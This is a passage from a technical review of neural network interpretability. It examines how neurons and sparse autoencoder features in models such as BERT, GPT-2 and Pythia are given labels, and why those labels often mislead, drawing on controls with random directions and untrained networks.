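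Annotator error is the third cause. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25. The main results required both annotators to find a pattern, which matters because at least one saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random draws. Expectations can make such errors worse. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, a study of an image classifier, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) warned that people looking for a particular property are more likely to notice it. The annotators in the BERT study were less exposed to this bias because they didn't know how the sentences were selected.

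Another control would be to split the Quora questions into two halves and compare the top sentences from each. If the apparent meaning of neuron 221 changed between the halves, sampling variation could explain part of the change between Quora and Wikipedia.

### Testing each dataset separately

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Combining the datasets into one is not an adequate substitute. In the invented example, maths questions score 4.6 for the random direction and no Wikipedia topic scores above 1.0, so the combined top ten contains only maths questions and the chemistry pattern disappears. For the first coordinate, songs and dated events tie at 5, so the combined list would probably make the coordinate look polysemantic.

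Hidden patterns like this would be common in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets and found that their ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset scored higher than any from the other, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one dataset.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

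Some directions may still have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common as we move along a direction, wherever we start.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept forms clusters, but no direction leads steadily towards it.

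For example, we could sort the sentences of each dataset by a coordinate, divide them into five equal groups from lowest to highest, and record the percentage about maths in each group. Invented results for the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of concept | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 |
| Dataset-level | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 5, 3, 6, 4, 5 |
| Local | 4, 12, 2, 1, 10 | 5, 1, 9, 3, 6 |

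The top ten sentences aren't enough to distinguish these cases. A small cluster of maths questions at the far end of the last group could fill the top ten in any of the three rows. A global concept might also not be obvious from the top ten, because sentences usually involve several concepts and these ten may share something else.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this kind of grouping to look for global concepts, using single words instead of topics. For each of 915 words and symbols that appeared at least 100 times in every dataset, they checked whether its frequency always rose or always fell from one group to the next across the five groups. This would happen 1.7% of the time if the five frequencies were in random order. In individual datasets, it happened for between 22.7% and 29.6% of coordinate-word pairs.

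Only 1.9% of the pairs had such a trend in all four datasets, but if trends in different datasets were unrelated, we would expect about 0.5%, the product of the four observed rates. The 1.7% chance rate applies only to a single dataset. In most of these pairs, about 1.6% of the total, the frequency rose in all four datasets or fell in all four. Unrelated trends would agree in direction this way only one time in eight. This is good evidence that some directions in BERT's sentence vectors are consistently related to particular words.

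Naming a coordinate after one of these words would still give it too specific a meaning. The 1.9% comes to about 13,000 word-coordinate pairs, an average of 17 words per coordinate. Many coordinates also share the same word. The frequency of quotation marks had a steady trend along 125 coordinates, and the frequency of "can" along 120. The words with the most trends were mainly common ones such as "is", "was", "if" and "she", and their trends might reflect the difference between questions and statements or between kinds of narration. The rates also cover only coordinates, so random directions might show just as many trends.

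### Labels that do not depend on a dataset

One way to avoid the problem is to search for a neuron's ideal input without a dataset. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried this for 924 coordinates across all 12 of BERT's layers. They too studied the 768 outputs of each layer, not its feed-forward neurons. They started with a random input vector and adjusted it step by step to raise one coordinate as far as possible.

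The resulting vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each coordinate produced only 1.3. The vectors also did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.12 (1 means the same direction), lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For one coordinate in the last layer, the three closest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". Labeling this coordinate "contradiction" would ignore the beetles, and even "contradictory" had a similarity of only 0.19. When Baeumel and colleagues raised groups of 250 to 450 coordinates together, the vectors came close to real words.

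These results are evidence against labelling a single coordinate with a word. They are weaker evidence about what the coordinate does when BERT reads text, because text never produces inputs like the optimised vectors.

### Feed-forward neurons with changing and stable labels

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar illusion in feed-forward neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models for research. The neuron fires on many unrelated phrases, including the end of "prime factors". The researchers first searched 300 million tokens of the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic papers, and then 10 billion tokens from another part of it. In the larger search, 16 of the top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to. A neuron's apparent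 meaning can therefore depend on how much text researchers search, as well as which text.

Other feed-forward neurons had much more stable labels. One fired on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Another fired on French text. Gurnee and colleagues recorded these neurons' activations on all tokens, not just the ones that activated them most strongly, and then set the neurons to zero. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

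This is much stronger evidence for a label than a list of top sentences. But the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and Gurnee and colleagues stressed how hard it is to rule out rare triggers. Another neuron distinguished academic paper titles from random text almost perfectly, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare in random text to affect the score much. A test of the label "paper titles" should therefore deliberately include section headings.

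Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, suggested that neurons which promote one specific next word may avoid the illusion. They took the strongest examples for such neurons from the Pile and found that each of 50 sets of examples drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, most often between three and five. A pattern shared across such varied text is more convincing. However, they searched the components together, so they could have missed weaker patterns in any one of them. They acknowledged that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of text.

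### Datasets and random directions in newer models

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the choice of text matters for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature, and a language model then used the description to pick out the texts that activated it. They repeated this on the Pile, on C4 (a collection of web pages), on Wikipedia and on computer code. To measure consistency, they used a statistic that is 1 when every feature keeps its score and near 0 when the scores are unrelated. It was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus, both of which they class as poor.

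A correct label can score low on a new dataset. For example, a feature for computer code should be hard to test on Wikipedia. But consistency was also low when new examples came from the same dataset, at 0.18 and 0.07, so some of the apparent differences between datasets may come from using too few examples. The descriptions themselves remained similar by two automatic measures, so these results are more evidence of unstable scores than of the kind of change in meaning seen with neuron 221.

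Researchers have also tried random directions in newer models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept some parts of sparse autoencoders random, or close to random, and trained the rest as usual. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87 on an automatic test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The trained parts may explain some of this success, but the small gap shows that a high score is weak evidence that the directions themselves are meaningful.

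Interventions can separate trained and random directions more clearly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing random features had uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews another study, in which autoencoders with random output directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling how a model decides which person a sentence refers to. But Korznikov and colleagues found that the partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones on a different test, which involved editing facts in a model.

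## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and later tests of automatic labels

In the BERT study, two people read every set of ten sentences, so the researchers could cover only a few dozen neurons and random directions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, in 48 layers of 6,400, which is too many for people to read ten sentences for each. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human readers. They published a label for every neuron, along with a score for the label. Researchers have since adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

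### Writing and scoring a label

The procedure uses three models. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes the labels and the simulator tests them, and Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, while software records the neuron's activation at every token.
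2. The explainer receives the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, with a number beside each token, and writes a short label.
3. The simulator receives the label and some new excerpts, without the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

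Neuron 1 in the invented layer had activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 4 on "see you Monday or Friday". A simulator given the label "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the activations, which is 0.92. The difference in scale doesn't affect the score, which is below 1 only because the neuron fires twice as strongly on "Friday" as on "Monday". But a simulator given the label "capitalised words" would make the same predictions on these five tokens and also score 0.92.

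The choice of excerpts therefore matters a lot. Atkinson and Feucht point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), that most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues' usual test combined five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. This test mainly measures whether a label distinguishes the neuron's strongest triggers from ordinary text.

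They also proposed a score based on an intervention. The experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. For comparison, the experimenter replaces the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

If the average changes the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations change them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. A label that predicts the activations perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This score gives more weight to the activations that affect the output. But it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

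### Low scores and a few high ones

According to OpenAI's announcement, which shares the paper's title, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The top 1,000 scored between 0.83 and 0.98 and came mostly from the first few layers. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. Lee and colleagues generated new labels with GPT-4 for ten random neurons in each layer and scored them with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. These labels averaged 0.12.

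OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people, and that most of the neurons with high-scoring labels were "not very interesting". It also noted that a short phrase may be unable to describe a polysemantic neuron, or a neuron for a concept that people have no word for. The labels also don't cover a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. Because a label describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

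The way the activations were presented to GPT-4 does not seem to explain the low scores. Lee and colleagues tried simpler formats, such as the plain text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most strongly. This raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 but made no significant difference to GPT-4's.

Their results also show that a label can convince people without predicting a neuron's activations well. Five of the paper's authors used OpenAI's online display of each neuron's activations to rate labels from 1 to 5 for neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. They did not know which format had produced which label. GPT-4's labels in the original format averaged 4.37, roughly "agree that this is a good explanation". But for neurons chosen by the same rule, labels written in the same way had an average correlation of only 0.23 in the simulation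 test. That gap is wide, even though GPT-3.5 may have simulated the neurons badly and picking neurons with high scores makes lower scores likely on a second try.

Bills and colleagues got much higher scores by labeling directions instead of single neurons. They started with random directions and alternated between writing a label for each direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. In layer 10, the average score rose to 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the scores for single neurons. The model's concepts may lie along such directions. However, the search only requires that a label can predict activation along a direction, not that the model uses the direction, so it may also find directions that are easy to describe but have no particular function.

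OpenAI later found that it had recorded the activations using a slightly different version of GELU from the one in GPT-2, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory. In GPT-2 small, the typical error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly with either version, so the mistake probably changed few labels.

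### Precision and recall of the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They tested each label as they had tested the weekday neuron's, on new sentences and on phrases that made the neuron fire. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases per label for the sentences, and to judge whether the label covered the phrases that made the neuron fire. In a manual check, over 95% of the resulting sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the bad and ambiguous ones.

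Their examples include both kinds of error:

| Label | Fired on | Did not fire on | Also fired in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | Twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" | A software engineer writing code |
| Technology, especially Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" | A restraining order |
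| Colours | "violet" | "magenta" | Opening a bakery |

Two measures summarise these errors. Precision is the share of the texts covered by the label on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of the texts on which the neuron fires that the label covers. Suppose that a neuron fires on 200 tokens, its label picks out 100 tokens, and 60 tokens are in both groups. Precision is 60/100 = 0.6 and recall is 60/200 = 0.3. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either of them is low:

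F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.4

The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. The neurons failed to fire on about a third of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels missed about half of the phrases that made the neurons fire. When Huang and colleagues matched the labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels do contain information about their neurons. But these were the best 0.6% of labels, and someone relying on one of them would often be wrong.

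Recall depends on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A higher threshold might improve recall by excluding weak, miscellaneous triggers. It would not improve precision, because a neuron that doesn't activate above zero on "magenta" wouldn't pass a higher threshold either.

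A label can score above 0.8 and still often be wrong because the simulation test uses only ten excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test will reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. Five of them are the excerpts with the highest activations, which contain "2000". The other five are random. If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of these five does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test catches the error because half of the sentences written for this label would contain "2001".

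They also tested whether groups of neurons with similar labels would do better, by training a linear classifier to recognise the labelled concept from the activations of several neurons. With 16 neurons chosen by their labels, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of this success came from the classifier and very little from the labels. With a single neuron the difference was much larger, at 0.60 for one chosen by its label and 0.29 for a random one.

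Many of the labels are also vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in a label about pizza and related food, which could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. This vagueness makes labels hard to refute and hard to use. Huang and colleagues suggested that explanations in a programming language might work better, since everyone would read them the same way.

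### Labels as a guide to the model's behaviour

The second half of the audit tested whether labels help find the neurons the model uses. Huang and colleagues picked four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together account for about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depend on these concepts, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

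For each task, they swapped activations between prompts, as in the weekday example, but for a percentage of a layer's neurons at once. They chose the neurons in three ways: at random, by how well the concept's label had scored, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

The neurons chosen by label did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. For example, someone using the labels to edit the model's knowledge of capitals would have done about as well by choosing neurons at random. The exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen by label did better than random neurons but far worse than those chosen by activation.

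The comparison slightly favours the third group, because Huang and colleagues used the test prompts to select it. It still shows that better neurons were available to choose, so the labels' poor result was not simply due to the neurons having no effect. However, no single neuron could change the answer on any task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons (about 1,280) that best followed the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the swaps had an effect only when they covered several layers in a row. Even a perfect label for one neuron would therefore explain little about how GPT-2 XL recalls a capital.

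### Cheaper labels and more of them

Automatic labels became much more common after 2023, mainly for sparse autoencoder features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Many people now encounter labels through Neuronpedia, an online directory of neurons and features. Its users can still request labels with OpenAI's original prompt on the *oai_token-act-pair* page, which offers newer models to write the labels.

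A newer explainer model may give a neuron a different label instead of refining the earlier one. Neuronpedia lists two labels for one neuron in GPT-2 small, both written with the OpenAI prompt. GPT-4 Turbo labeled it as firing on names of people and places, while GPT-5 labeled it as firing on mentions of a particular basketball player and on repeated digits and patterns that resemble ASCII art. The page gives no score for either label. GPT-5's label is easier to test because it is more specific and mentions two unrelated triggers, but it is not necessarily correct.

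### The same sentence in another script

A label such as "political leaders" names a concept without mentioning a language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether such labels hold outside English, using sparse autoencoder features of Google's Gemma-3-27B. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

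Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. To find features that respond to meaning, he kept those that fired on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version. He then used a language model to discard features whose labels described grammar, script or language instead of content. For the remaining features, he counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

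| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the fourth, which was in Serbian Cyrillic.

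The gap between English and Serbian arises partly because every selected feature had already fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentence. Karne also recorded features only at the last token, and the last word of a translation may differ in meaning from the last word of the original. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the difference grew from almost nothing in layer 16 to a ratio of 1.35 in layer 53. Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that were rare in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four.

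The labels described the texts they came from reasonably well. Labels from two different language models gave almost the same ratio between the scripts, and the results hardly changed when Karne put back the features he had discarded because of their labels. The failure is therefore mostly in the features, but the labels are misleading because they leave out the features' limits. A label such as "political leaders, mainly in English and Russian" would be closer to the evidence. Leaving out the limits could be serious if someone used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model that also works in Serbian.

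### Generating texts or images from the label

Huang and colleagues tested labels by building new sentences from them. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a similar test into their labelling procedure for neurons in image classifiers. They first keep only neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. They sort each neuron's top 20 images into groups, so that a polysemantic neuron can have several labels, and choose the best-matching descriptions for each group from a fixed list. They then generate new images from each description and record how often the neuron's activation on them reaches the top 1% of its activations on ordinary images.

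The images that most strongly activated one neuron suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and new pictures were needed to see which label fit better. Pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time and pictures of small round beards only 26% of the time, so Ji and colleagues rejected the beard label.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their labels activated the neurons 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this gain comes from discarding every label that scores below the average and then averaging the rest. If four labels scored 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the average would rise from 55% to 85% without any label getting better. Without this verification step, their method reached 73%, so about half of the improvement comes from choosing and grouping the images, and the rest from discarding labels that failed.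 Discarding bad labels is useful, but the 86% is not a success rate for all neurons.

The test also covers only one kind of error. It checks whether the neuron fires on what the label describes, which Huang and colleagues call precision, but not whether it also fires on many other things. The test changes the input and not the activations, although Ji and colleagues call it an intervention. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. This is evidence that the network uses the neuron, and the labels of GPT-2 neurons lacked evidence of this kind.

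### Labels for what a unit does

All of these labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron or feature. In the invented layer, the factor that fires on "Monday" and "Friday" promotes the word "afternoon", which a reader would not guess from the label "weekdays". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for labeling features by their effect on the model's output. The first ranks the model's vocabulary by how strongly the feature's output vector promotes each word, much as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. The second amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. A language model then turns the list of words into a label.

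Working mainly with sparse autoencoder features, they found that these labels were better at predicting how amplifying a feature would change the model's text. Labels written from activating texts were still better at predicting when a feature fires, and combining the two worked best overall. This fits the distinction between claims about when a feature fires and claims about how the model uses it.

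Amplifying features has also become a common way to check their labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, discuss an example from Anthropic, whose researchers set a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. The model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The change fits the label, but it would also fit the label "bridges". One striking answer is also little evidence of how the feature behaves in other conversations.

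Anthropic has used labelled features in work on social bias, one of the closest things to a safety test in this literature. In a 2024 study that Ronge and colleagues describe, Durmus and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" and found that the model's bias score on a set of test questions fell. They recommended treating automatic labels as hypotheses, and checked their labels by turning features up and down and seeing whether the output changed "in intuitive ways". This is better than relying on activations alone, but a person who knows the label can easily see its influence in an ambiguous text. A stricter check would hide the labels, mix in texts produced by amplifying other features, and ask people to match each text with its label.

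Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a feature as representing a concept only if it activated reliably on the concept and changing it changed the concept's role in the output. Like Anthropic, they could extract features and steer the model with them. But the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the amplification and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Some features also activated in unexpected places. For example, a feature that responds partly to spelling could look like a pure coffee feature until someone tested it on text containing "coffin", which shares its first four letters with "coffee".

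The study by Ronge and colleagues shows that the successful demonstrations do not automatically carry over, and they conclude that such methods are not yet reliable enough for safety-critical applications. However, they call their study an initial test, and it used a different model from Anthropic's, so it can't show that the features of Claude 3 Sonnet are equally fragile.

### Spotting the intruder

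Another kind of test can be run before anyone has written a label. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which group words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. These groups have the same problem as NMF factors, since each is a list of weights without a name.

In the word intrusion test, people see a topic's five most heavily weighted words mixed with an intruder, a word that has a low weight in this topic but a high weight in another. They might see "Monday", "Friday", "copper", "Tuesday", "weekend" and "Sunday". If nearly everyone picks "copper", the other five words have something obvious in common. If the choices are spread evenly, about one person in six finds the intruder by chance, and any name for the topic would probably give it a meaning it doesn't have. Some of the models that best predicted new documents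 produced topics that people found harder to recognise. A good statistical fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's parts will mean anything to a person, and the same caution applies to factors chosen for their low reconstruction error.

An intrusion test has an advantage over asking annotators to find a pattern, because each answer is either right or wrong. If the BERT study had used one, its annotators could have answered incorrectly.

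This test would not have prevented the illusion, however, because it measures only whether the strongest examples belong together. The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 were all about song titles, so people would easily have spotted a question about plumbing. They would have done equally well on many of the random directions. A harder version would use an intruder that fits the proposed label but does not activate the neuron. For example, if a neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday", nobody could pick "Thursday" out of a list of weekdays, and that failure would show that the label is too broad.

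In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) named the concepts before training the model, the reverse of the usual order. Their system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and marked where each concept occurs in more than a trillion tokens of text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to represent these concepts in a special layer just before the output. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and an unnamed remainder. The units in this layer therefore differ from ordinary feed-forward neurons and from features that a sparse autoencoder finds after training.

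Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with human annotators on whether people can interpret the concepts in this library. This needs a separate test because an automatic system may well produce categories that mean nothing to a reader. But even if people recognise a concept perfectly in the texts, the model's unit for it may respond to something slightly different. Madsen and colleagues also measure how accurately the model predicts the concepts and how much of its output passes through them, and both figures improved as they trained larger models. Even a complete list of the named concepts behind an answer may leave out part of what produced it, because some of the output does not pass through them.

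Human tests of labels are also imprecise unless they are large. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, planned a study in which paid raters judge whether a label fits each of a set of images, and their judgments are correlated with the neuron's activations. At about $2.20 per neuron-label pair, the best design used three raters and 180 images. He expected the correlation to be off by around 20% to 25%, depending on how he combined the ratings. Testing one label for every neuron in a model the size of GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000 at that price.

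## Factors and labels found in untrained networks

A label can predict a feature's activations well even if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned. One control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. If the untrained network's features are as easy to label as the trained network's, then being easy to label is poor evidence that a feature was learned.

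### Labelling the features of random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random values from before training | Random values from before training |
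| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

The noise control has all its trained weights but cannot recognise words, because a word such as "dog" enters the network as a different vector each time. In the other four versions, a token always has the same embedding.

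For each version, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

The same model tested the labels in a task called fuzzing. It received a label and excerpts with some tokens marked, and predicted whether the feature fired on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

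In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. The problem therefore seems worse in larger models, which people most want to understand.

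Label scores also depended little on the quality of the autoencoder. Some of the autoencoders for Pythia-1B had only twice as many features as dimensions, with four features active at a time. They rebuilt the activations much less accurately than the larger autoencoders did, but their labels scored about as well.

### Labels that name more than a word

The features of the random networks show how a label can score well and still claim too much. Heap and colleagues published the strongest examples for a random sample of features from Pythia-6.9B, including these:

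| Version | Token in the top three examples | Contexts | Part of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | "trainers" | A tennis club, medical simulators, running shoes | People who train others |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | "tasks" | Earning cryptocurrency, the work of mitochondria | Jobs and responsibilities, often professional |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | "Stark" | Starkville, a lighting company, Tony Stark | People or entities with authority |

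The step 0 network had not been trained on any text, so it could not have learned that trainers train people. That meaning came from the language model that wrote the label. "The word 'trainers'" would describe these examples better, including those where the word means shoes.

The fuzzing test does little to rule out such labels. Given the label "people who train others", a model will easily pick an excerpt with "trainers" marked over one with "the" marked. To expose the mistake, the test would need excerpts with "coach" or "instructor" marked, since the feature should also fire on those words if the label is right.

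A label that names only the word would be accurate and could be used to find the word in a text. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network performs a basic computation, since it carries information about its input from layer to layer. The autoencoder may describe that computation correctly, but the label is not evidence that training created a concept.

### How many words a feature covers

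Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy of this distribution:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation over the examples used to write the feature's label. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. If a feature fires equally on "trainers", "coach", "teacher" and "tutor", each share is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits.

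In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, which is consistent with features tied to one or a few words. The noise control had consistently high entropy, so a high value alone does not show that a feature is abstract.

The trained model differed from the random networks in that some of its features had both high entropy and a high label score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens and a label could still predict when. In the random networks, features that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse labels. Average label scores don't show this difference because a feature for one word and a feature for a concept can both score 0.95.

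The examples for one feature in layer 16 of the trained Pythia-6.9B include house numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German addresses. The feature's label describes numbers used as identifiers in "formal documents, academic papers, and technical texts". It scored 0.957, even though it misses the addresses, which are the most striking thing the examples have in common. A label can therefore score highly while claiming too much for a random network or overlooking what a trained network has learned.

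Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature for an arbitrary mixture of words would also have high entropy.

### Structure that comes from the text

Random weights do not scramble the input as thoroughly as one might expect. Suppose that three tokens have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that the network multiplies them by this table of random weights:

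| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 2 | 1 |
| Second output | −1 | 3 |

The results are (2, −1), (1, 3) and (3, 2). Each token still has its own direction, and every occurrence of a token has the same vector. An autoencoder can learn one feature per direction, and someone can label the features by looking at the tokens.

The same holds for sums of many features. If an activation vector x is a table D of directions multiplied by a few active strengths z, then multiplying x by a weight matrix W gives

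W x = W (D z) = (W D) z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same, so anything that was rarely active before the multiplication is still rarely active after it. Text has this sparse structure because most words are absent from most positions. The residual stream also carries each token's embedding forward, although attention and the feed-forward layers add other vectors to it.

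A transformer also has nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested small random feed-forward networks. They passed word vectors through these networks and trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs. The outputs were easier to rebuild from a few features than the inputs. Passing unstructured random vectors through such networks had a similar effect, so random networks may add some sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues did not determine how much each explanation contributes to their results with full transformers.

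The noise control differed from the trained model only in lacking consistent word vectors, so its poor scores support the explanation based on word identity.

If this explanation is right, the problem should also be smaller where useful concepts do not correspond to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A chess concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once depends on the whole position, so a network cannot get it from the last move alone.

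*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) likewise found a clear difference in language models. It searches small groups of a model's own dimensions for features that cover related words, without training an autoencoder. On 175 candidate features, random versions of the models gave these results:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Random features scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
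| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

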